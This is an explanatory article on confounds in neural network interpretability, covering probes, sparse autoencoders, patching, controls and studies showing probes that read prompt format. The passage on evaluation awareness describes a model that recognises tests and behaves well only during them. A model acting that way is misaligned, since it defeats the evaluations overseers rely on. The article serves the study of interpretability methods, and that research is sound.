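# Confounds that can pass for mechanisms in neural network interpretability

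## What claims about a network's internals assert, and how they can be wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal computations as well as its outputs. It typically produces claims such as "this layer represents whether the user is angry". Such a claim can be false even when the experiment ran properly and the measurement is real, because something other than the claimed mechanism, called a confound, may have produced the measurement.

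False claims of this kind matter because people want to act on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting their behavior in untested situations.

### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text: at each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to that one and brings over a weighted mixture of what is there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.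 Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

vector after layer = vector before layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

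An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A "feature" is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept, whether or not it is a direction.

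### The tools

A **probe** is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. For an anger probe, they collect messages, label each one angry or calm, run them through the model, save the activations at one layer and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from those activations. Training the probe does not change the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that the model and the probe are only loosely linked, because they learn different tasks from different data, and the probe's accuracy depends on the model, the probe, and the task and data used to train each.

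A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which usually has several times more entries than the activation has dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

where a larger λ pushes more coefficients to zero. A researcher, or another language model, then looks at the texts on which an entry is active and gives it a name such as "legal language". The training never produces the name. It is a guess about what the texts have in common.

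Other tools change the activations to measure the effect on the output. **Ablation** removes part of them, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average. **Activation patching** copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the first prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying one layer's activation from the second run into the first changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carried something that affects the answer. The effect is the model's score on the normal run minus its score on the altered run. **Steering** adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour. The direction is often a difference between two averages, such as the average activation on angry texts minus the average on calm ones.

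**Circuit discovery** looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. One automatic method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal at each connection with the signal from a corrupted version of the input, and deletes the connection if the score barely changes. The remaining connections form the circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate all these effects at once, but less accurately.

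### Four claims of rising strength

Reports on all of these tools tend to say that a network "represents," "encodes" or "tracks" something. Any of these verbs can express at least four different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

**The information is present.** This claim means that someone can recover the label from the activations. The evidence is a probe's accuracy on examples it did not train on, compared with a baseline. Belinkov asks what to make of a score of 87.8, which can't be interpreted without one. It may be poor compared with always guessing the most common label, or with the same probe's score on a network with random weights. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence of absence, since a different probe might have succeeded. Presence is also a modest claim, since the early activations contain the words of the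 prompt just because those words were the input.

**The model uses it.** This claim asserts that the information affects the output, which probing cannot establish. In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, and their results vary. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from the activations and found that removing a property sometimes did little harm to the model's performance, even when the property was easy to probe for.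 Such a result doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the property, because a network can hold a spare copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

**This component computes it.** This claim also assigns the computation to a particular place in the network. Removing a head may disrupt the behaviour only because the head passes along what an earlier layer computed. Barez and colleagues ask for tests of necessity (the behaviour suffers when the component is removed), sufficiency (the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything else) and specificity (other behaviours don't change). The first two need a comparison with randomly chosen components of the same size. Few circuits do well on all three tests. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, leaving the rest to unidentified components.

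**This is the algorithm.** The claim now covers the steps and the intermediate values. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a small attention-only transformer predicts C. One head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. A later head, at the second B, attends to that position and raises the probability of C. An account like this makes predictions that a location alone does not. Causal scrubbing tests them by swapping in activations from other inputs that the account treats as equivalent. If the account is right, the behaviour should survive the swap. The account that seems natural to a human may also be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as a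 person would, it had learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue this using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals). A claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt is a counterfactual,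 and requires still more evidence.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal reading required. Five treated a success score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour, as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so in part. The other two made the distinction, and both were written to criticise such scores. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand and a single person coded them, so the results are not an estimate of how common this practice is in published work, though the sample includes some of the field's most prominent papers.

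### A worked example: anger and capital letters

A confound is a factor other than the claimed mechanism that would produce the same result. Statisticians often use the word more narrowly, to mean a common cause that makes two things move together. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a layer's activations may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The wider sense is more useful in interpretability, where the confound can also be in the data set or the tool.

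Suppose a researcher collects 200 messages to train and test an anger probe.

| | In capitals | In lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 90 | 10 |
| Calm | 10 | 90 |

A detector that flags every message in capitals, and uses nothing else, would be right about 90 of the angry messages and 90 of the calm ones, or 90% of the 200. A probe with 90% accuracy on this data might therefore have found anger in the activations, or it might equally have found capital letters, and its accuracy doesn't show which. Testing on a random held-out part of the data does not help, because that part will have roughly the same proportions. Capitalisation is a nuisance attribute here, meaning a property of the input that is distinct from the target concept but correlated with it in the data.

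The researcher can expose the problem by writing messages that break the correlation, with angry ones in lower case ("i have asked four times and nobody has bothered to answer") and calm ones in capitals ("THANKS, THE PARCEL CAME THIS MORNING"). The capitals detector gets every one of these wrong, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 0%. A probe that reads anger should score about as well as before. On a balanced set, with 50 messages in each cell of the table, the capitals detector scores 50%, which is chance. The original data already held 20 messages that break the correlation, and the researcher could have reported the accuracy on those separately without collecting new data, though 20 is a small sample.

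Real probes will often score somewhere in between, because a classifier can use both cues. Even an ideal anger probe may not need to ignore capitals altogether, since people do use them to shout. A good score on the new messages shows that the probe isn't relying on capitals, but it could still be relying on swear words, exclamation marks or message length. A bad score means that this probe hasn't provided evidence that the activations contain anger, though another probe still might.

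An intervention does not necessarily remove the confound. Suppose steering the model along the probe's direction makes it reply in capitals. A rater who takes capitals for shouting will mark the replies as angry, and the study will appear to have causal evidence that the direction represents anger.

### Controls

A control is a comparison in which the claimed mechanism is absent and everything else is kept the same. If the result still appears, the mechanism was not needed to produce it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an example from image recognition. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision, and they tend to look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the network, and found that the two were very similar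 in many cases. Human eyes also pick out edges, which partly explains why the maps had persuaded people.

A control can rule out only the confounds it tests for. Suppose we shuffle the anger probe's labels, so that "angry" and "calm" are assigned to messages at random. A probe trained on the shuffled labels will score about 50% on new messages, 40 points below the original. This gap doesn't show that the original probe detects anger, because the capitals detector beats the shuffled version by the same 40 points. Shuffling labels, which Hewitt and Liang introduced to probing in a somewhat different form, catches a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a nuisance attribute present in the activations.

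In intervention experiments, a shuffled-label control can reveal a confound that a random-direction control misses. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers, and the experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the planted cue. In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the cue accounted for 95% of the variance it was meant to predict. Editing activations along it changed the model's predictions more than editing along a random direction with matching geometry, on all three repetitions. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so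 most of the cue's apparent influence did not depend on fitting the direction to the correct labels.

The evidence for a mechanism is therefore the amount by which the effect exceeds the control's. Experiments can only approximate the ideal of keeping everything else the same. Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length can still produce edits of unequal size, and recommends matching whatever the inference depends on, then measuring and reporting what does not match. A failed control also does not prove the opposite claim. In this experiment, it left open whether the explanations use the cue, and the paper's verdict is "not established".

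Confounds can enter at almost any stage of a study. A probe may detect the prompt's format instead of the concept. A finding may persist after researchers randomise the network or the tool, which means it depended little on what the network had learned. The answer may leak into the test, or researchers may have selected the examples, layers or circuits they show from a much larger set. An intervention may affect everything the model does, or change the output through an unintended pathway. The analysis code may contain an error. Even without these problems, several explanations may fit the same evidence.

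## Probes that read the format of the prompt

The capitals detector in the anger example failed on every message that broke the correlation. A probe that uses both the concept and the nuisance attribute may look perfect even on those messages. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a little algebra. Let T be 1 for an angry message and 0 for a calm one, and let N be 1 for capitals and 0 for lower case. One probe's score is T. Another's is T + aN, where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.6, the scores are:

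| Message | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, capitals | 1 | 1.6 |
| Angry, lower case | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, capitals | 0 | 0.6 |
| Calm, lower case | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. In both columns every angry message scores higher than every calm one, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. It stays at 1 if the test set is balanced, and even if the set contains only angry messages in lower case and calm ones in capitals. But if someone retypes a calm message in capitals, the first score stays at 0 and the second rises to 0.6. Real activations are noisy, so mixing in N usually reduces accuracy on some inputs, though perhaps too little to notice. The direct test is to change N while holding T fixed and see whether the score changes.

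With language models, the nuisance attribute is often the format of the prompt. Researchers tend to take positive and negative examples from different data sets, which differ in layout, vocabulary and typical length.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that could tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test, which would make the test uninformative. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and several groups have looked for it with probes. They usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions (the "evaluation" examples) from messages that people sent to a chatbot (the "deployment" examples). Most benchmark questions follow rigid templates such as multiple choice, and chat messages don't, so a probe could separate the two by format alone, without detecting evaluation awareness.

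Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two factors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The experiment used a crossed design, in which every combination of concept and nuisance attribute appears in the data:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages, rewritten as benchmark questions |
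| Free-form | First turns of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT messages |

Four of the datasets are benchmarks: MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science, GSM8K tests arithmetic, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues. ShareGPT is a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Devbunova used only the user's first message from each.

These first messages had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions, so a probe could have separated them by length. To prevent this, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. Devbunova matched only this pair by length. The rewritten messages are slightly longer, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

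Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the messages. It first sorted them by type of task, and only those that suited a benchmark template were kept. For a multiple-choice rewrite, it was instructed to keep the original request, give exactly four options, leave the right one unmarked and avoid any suggestion of a test. In a separate version, it used no template and changed only the tone, to formal academic prose.

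The standard probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, as in earlier work. A second, "paired" probe trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The percentages show how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
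| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Putting an ordinary request into a benchmark template made the standard probe classify it as evaluation. The probe classified about 0% of the academic rewrites as evaluation, so the template was responsible, not the formal tone. Results at the other reported layers, from 8 to 31, were nearly identical.

Devbunova got the 94.5% only after removing answers that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in against its instructions, for example after an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with those answers in place, and 94–95% without them. The leaked answers had hidden part of the confound rather than inflating the result, which is the usual worry. The probe used the activation at the last token, so a likely reason is that a prompt with an answer at the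 end no longer finishes the way a benchmark question does.

It is debatable whether format is a confound here. Four lettered options are good evidence of a test, and a model that recognises tests may well do so from such cues. If Llama represented the rewritten messages as tests, even a perfect probe for evaluation awareness would flag them. The 94.5% figure measures errors about where the prompts came from, and the experiment has no independent measure of whether Llama represented them as tests. Chat-style prompts that include an explicit statement that they are tests would help, because a probe for awareness should flag them and a probe for templates should not. Still, the result undermines the usual evidence for awareness probes, because a probe could separate benchmark questions from chats by format alone.

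### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context, meaning that it responds to whether a prompt belongs to an evaluation, whatever its format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) repeats this conclusion, calling the result "a genuine context signal". The design can't establish this, because context still correlates with the source of the text. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation group does. For instance, a probe that recognised ShareGPT requests by their topics could score about as well. The test set can't expose this, since it is 20% of the same pool and contains the same sources. It may also contain rewritten versions of training messages, which is a form of leakage.

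The paired probe classified 100% of the MuTual prompts as evaluation, which is suspiciously good. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue and describes the result as an approximation of the original task. It is hard to see how a model could tell from the opening line of a conversation that it was being tested. The prompts' source or short length would explain the score more easily than awareness of being tested would.

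Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe had been trained on prompts from these sources, and both classified all 920 evaluation prompts as deployment. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The result is also evidence against the model having a general ability to recognise evaluation. It is not conclusive, because a harmful request can look like real misuse, so even a model that was good at spotting tests might miss it.

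A stronger experiment would test the probe on benchmarks and chats from sources that were not used in training. It could also rewrite MMLU questions as casual messages, keeping their content the same, to fill the free-form evaluation group.

These results don't show that the model lacks evaluation awareness, and Devbunova explicitly does not claim this. The study used linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may differ, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues in its title that they do. However, one of its comparisons is between GSM8K problems and chatbot conversations from WildChat, so format and context again vary together.

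### When the label is the data set

The paired probe at least had ShareGPT messages in two formats. In some studies each label has exactly one data set, and then no analysis of the same data can separate them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built such a study on purpose, to imitate common practice. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 250 tasks of each of three kinds:

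- deduction, or applying rules, from LogiQA 2.0
- induction, or generalising from cases, from ARC-Challenge
- abduction, or choosing the best explanation, from αNLI

A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and the three kinds formed neatly separate clusters. A researcher could easily have published this as evidence that the model represents each kind of reasoning differently.

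Sahoo and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe to predict which data set a task came from, and it also scored 100%. It had to, because every deductive task came from LogiQA and every LogiQA task counted as deductive, so the second probe had the same labels under different names. The check is still worth running because it draws attention to the problem.

In their main test, they used regression to predict the activations from the source data set, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they conclude that format accounts for the whole separation.

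That conclusion is too strong. Subtracting whatever the source predicts removes the average difference between the data sets, which here is also the average difference between the kinds of reasoning. If Qwen3 did have a direction for deduction, the regression would have attributed it to LogiQA and removed it too. Sahoo and colleagues concede in their limitations that the procedure may remove real signal, and they suggest that later work regress out only the number of options and the response length.

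Their other checks are inconclusive. A classifier that saw only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, which looks like a mistake. Only the αNLI tasks have two options, so the option count identifies all of them, and guessing between the other two kinds should give about 67% overall. With αNLI left out, the remaining tasks all had four options and the probe was still nearly perfect, so it wasn't relying on the option count alone. They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each kind. The closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time, which is above chance, but the descriptions were hand-written and the similarity measure was crude. A steering experiment found no significant advantage over random directions, but it covered at most 15 tasks.

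So neither the 100% accuracy nor the fall to chance is evidence about whether the model represents kinds of reasoning. To find out, researchers would need deductive, inductive and abductive questions in the same format and from the same source.

### The wording of the contrast

Another way to avoid mixing sources is to present the same task twice, once as a test and once as ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, and none comes from the data sets used for testing. According to the paper, the resulting direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. But it may still depend on the wording chosen to convey "this is a test" and "this is ordinary use".

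Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much it depends. He wrote six passages that present the prompt as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, combined them in all 36 ways, and put exactly the same task text after each. Subtracting the average activation under the ordinary passage from the average under the test passage gave 36 directions per model. He then scored each direction on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public set of prompts with the labels "testing" and "deployment". The score is the one that earlier studies used:

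score = the largest value, over all layers, of |AUROC − 0.5|

Earlier studies disagreed on how this score changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues found that it rises, while Manek found the opposite. Noël could produce either result by changing the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and log model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15.

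Changing one of the two passages was enough to reverse the relationship between score and model size. In one comparison, the test passage always described a supervised trial with human monitors. When the ordinary passage described an agent halfway through a job for a user, scores rose with model size from 0.170 to 0.217 (correlation +0.94). When it described a private everyday chat, scores fell from 0.242 to 0.188 (correlation −0.82).

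Because each slope was based on only four models, Noël checked for noise by randomly splitting the scoring items in half and recalculating the slopes on each half. The slopes for the 36 combinations correlated at 0.78 between halves (0.87 after the usual correction for using half the items), so most of the variation comes from the wording. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 (six sizes) and OLMo-2 (four sizes).

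The directions also differ between wordings. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. What they share may be part of a concept of evaluation, but most of each direction is specific to its wording.

Noël also divided the variation in scores among its causes. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of it. A larger cause was that different wordings rank the models differently, and adding more test items doesn't help with that. The usual design, with one wording, had a reliability of 0.018, where 0.80 is a conventional target. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. If the true differences between models are as large as published scores imply, about nine wordings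 would be enough to reach the target. These figures depend on four models from one family and on passages that Noël wrote himself, and they varied in the other families.

Unreported technical choices also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to average over. When he included these choices in the analysis, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

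A separate check on the 400 scoring items used no language model activations. A simple classifier that counted words distinguished the testing items from the deployment items with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to testing, and "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. These results don't show that the probe uses those words, but they do mean a direction could score well by following format or vocabulary. Any probing study can run this control with little effort.

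To test how well a meaningless direction would score, Noël took the 204 prompt pairs behind Manek's published directions and randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This is a version of the control task, which the next section covers. Across four models and two prompt formats, the scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Some published directions clearly beat the scrambled ones, but this didn't hold under both formats for any model.

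Noël criticizes the measurement and leaves open whether models represent evaluation. One published result also held up under the only correction he could apply to it. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of +0.60 between score and model size across 15 models, and it fell only to +0.56 when he corrected for the advantage of picking the best layer.

Directions that work on one benchmark often fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model organism, meaning a model that researchers train to have the property they want to study. The probes had to predict when the model would produce a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Another direction would have looked excellent in a study that used only one benchmark, where it reached 0.931, but it was below chance on WildChat.

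### Tracing a probe back to words

Researchers can also ask which parts of a network produce a probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for four probes in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, sparse models that approximate an MLP using features somewhat like those of an SAE. They then traced each probe's score back through these features.

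Palit and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on pairs of sentences from ParaDetox, one toxic and the other a detoxified rewrite. They say that because both sentences have the same topic, the probe cannot rely on topical keywords and isolates the intent to harm. But detoxifying a sentence usually means removing its insults and swear words, so the pairs control for topic but leave vocabulary as the most obvious difference.

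The tracing suggests that the probe relies heavily on those words. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. The researchers labeled one as active on insults about a person's mental capacity and the other as active on strong expletives and slurs. Each was present in roughly half the prompts, and when either was active, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points and changed sign. A regression given only which features were present ranked prompts by toxicity score with a correlation of at least 0.66 at every layer and 0.86 at the best layer.

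This probe had 90% accuracy and might work well for filtering abusive comments, since swear words are part of what makes a sentence toxic. But it would be a mistake to claim that it detects intent. Researchers could test that claim with polite threats and friendly swearing.

The labels on the features may also be wrong. Palit and colleagues describe one feature as responding to expletives and slurs, but it also turned up in 87 of 100 film-review prompts for their sentiment probe, where they describe it as encoding the style of film reviews. It was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. The two descriptions don't fit together well, and film reviews contain few slurs. The regression also shows only a correlation. Removing features lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3, but the researchers removed about 190 at once, so the effect of these two features alone is unknown.

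Format is also a confound in their reasoning probe, which had to separate multi-step questions from simple recall questions. The multi-step questions came from HotpotQA and the recall questions from TriviaQA. One feature was present for 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts, and it responds to phrases such as "formal or casual". It seems to detect questions that offer a choice between two things, which are common in HotpotQA, so its presence is weak evidence that the model is reasoning.

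### Editing only the nuisance

Klein took the T + aN argument to real probes and changed only N in the input text. The study covers four settings in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation ("not", "never") |
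| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person ("I", "my") |

People had already written the edits for the restaurant reviews, changing the reviewer's opinion of the food but not of the service. Klein used a language model for the rest. It swapped names, pronouns and other gendered words in the biographies, and replaced short phrases in the Amazon reviews, so that "doesn't work" became "fails" and "Would recommend" became "I would recommend".

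An edit meant to change only the nuisance can easily change the target too. Two language models therefore judged each pair of texts without being told which was the original or what the edit was for. Klein kept a pair only if both models rated the target unchanged and reported no loss of fluency and no other major change in meaning. The models accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should change neither attribute. These edits show how much a score changes when the text changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

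The study reports five measures:

- **Decodability** is the probe's AUROC for the target on held-out texts with the same correlation as the training data. This is the number that papers usually report.
- **Leak** is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label, for example how well a "surgeon" score predicts gender among surgeons only.
- **Conflict** is the AUROC for the target on texts that break the training correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses. A probe that read only gender, backwards, would also do perfectly here, so this is a stress test and can't validate a probe by itself.
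- **Nuisance sensitivity** is the average change in score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. At 0 there is no overall shift. At 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.
- **Target sensitivity** is the same calculation for edits that change the target, available only for the restaurant reviews.

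For each setting and model Klein fitted 70 probes, varying the layer and the method. In the correlated condition the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training texts, the same proportion as in the anger table. This isn't an artificial extreme for the biographies, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women. Among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, nuisance sensitivity covered these ranges:

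| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Dozens of occupation probes matched the best AUROC, 0.998. In Qwen, changing the gender in a biography moved some of these probes' scores by 9% of the distance between nurse and surgeon and others by 42%, and accuracy did not predict which probes would move more. For the service probes, rewriting what a review said about the food could move the score most of the way to the opposite verdict on the service. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

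Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so a more accurate probe could be more or less sensitive to the nuisance. Target sensitivity was no better a guide to nuisance sensitivity, because all the leading restaurant probes responded strongly to changes in the service, including those that also responded to the food.

The two Amazon settings indicate that probes came to depend on nuisance features because of the correlation in their own training data. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%, against 30% of positive ones), while the first person is about equally common in both. If the natural connection with the target had caused the dependence, probes should have been more sensitive to negation. But under the same artificial correlation in training, a typical probe was more sensitive to the first person (0.12–0.17)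 than to negation (0.05–0.06).

Removing that correlation mostly removed the effect. When the nuisance agreed with the target in only half the training texts, the leading probes in the biography and Amazon settings had an average shift within 0.08 of zero. The restaurant probes improved less, with shifts of up to 0.28 in Qwen. Individual reviews also still shifted by a typical 0.25, though the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. The directions for food and service in the activations are similar (cosine 0.65–0.83), so a probe for one will tend to pick up some of the other even when trained on balanced data.

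Researchers can't always get balanced data, so Klein tested ways of choosing a better probe from the correlated data. Choosing the probe with the best conflict score takes some texts with nuisance labels but no edits. Klein also added probes from which the nuisance had been partly erased, by removing the average difference between, say, male and female surgeons before training. The regression by Sahoo and colleagues couldn't work this way, because all their deductive tasks came from one source and there was no difference within the class to measure. The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen probe, for Qwen and then Gemma:

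| | Most accurate | Best conflict score | Best conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Choosing by conflict score lowered the AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.012 on average and by at most 0.007 with the erased probes included. Choosing by the leak measure was less reliable and made the negation probes slightly worse.

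Erasure reduced probe performance more, by about 0.035, in a fifth setting that Klein reports separately, on comment toxicity, where the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The default probes were bad enough to make that loss worthwhile. Under correlated training, the most accurate toxicity scores tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. The judges rejected most of the edits in this setting, often because swapping the group changed what the comment claimed, but the ranking result doesn't depend on the edits.

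The edits are the weakest part of the method. The two judges often disagreed, and two other language models rated 12–22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as broken text or as having changed the opinion or a fact. For example, turning "not good" into "bad" removes a negation but also makes the review harsher. Klein could check the judges against existing human labels only for the restaurant reviews, where 94% of the accepted pairs were correct.

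An occupation probe that passes the gender test could still be responding to the length of the biography or to hospital names. Edits to the input text also don't test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

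## Findings that survive randomisation of the network or the tool

A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet a probe or an SAE applied to it can still produce what looks like a finding. For example, an untrained transformer that is given film reviews assigns each token a random vector, but uses the same vector every time that token appears. Reviews that contain "dreadful" therefore differ consistently from reviews that contain "superb". A probe trained on a few hundred labelled reviews can learn which vectors go with the bad ones, even though the network has only given each word its own code.

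Random layers preserve much of this information. A transformer layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the original token vector is still part of the total at the end. Even a layer that replaced the vector wouldn't necessarily destroy anything. Suppose a probe computes the score wx from an activation x, and a random square matrix W then transforms x. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so a second probe can compute exactly the same score from the transformed activation:

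wx = (wW⁻¹)(Wx)

Accuracy may drop with depth because nonlinear steps lose information and the second probe has to learn its weights from limited data. It can still be far above chance, so comparing a probe with guessing doesn't reveal the problem. The control is to repeat the analysis on a null model, a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, usually the same architecture with random weights.

### Saliency maps

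An influential early use of this control was on saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image and often resemble an edge detector's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot.

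Randomising a network's weights changed the simplest kind of saliency map, the gradient, which shows how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a network as simple as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Maps from GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer, also changed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. Maps from both of these methods stayed the same even when no trained weights remained.

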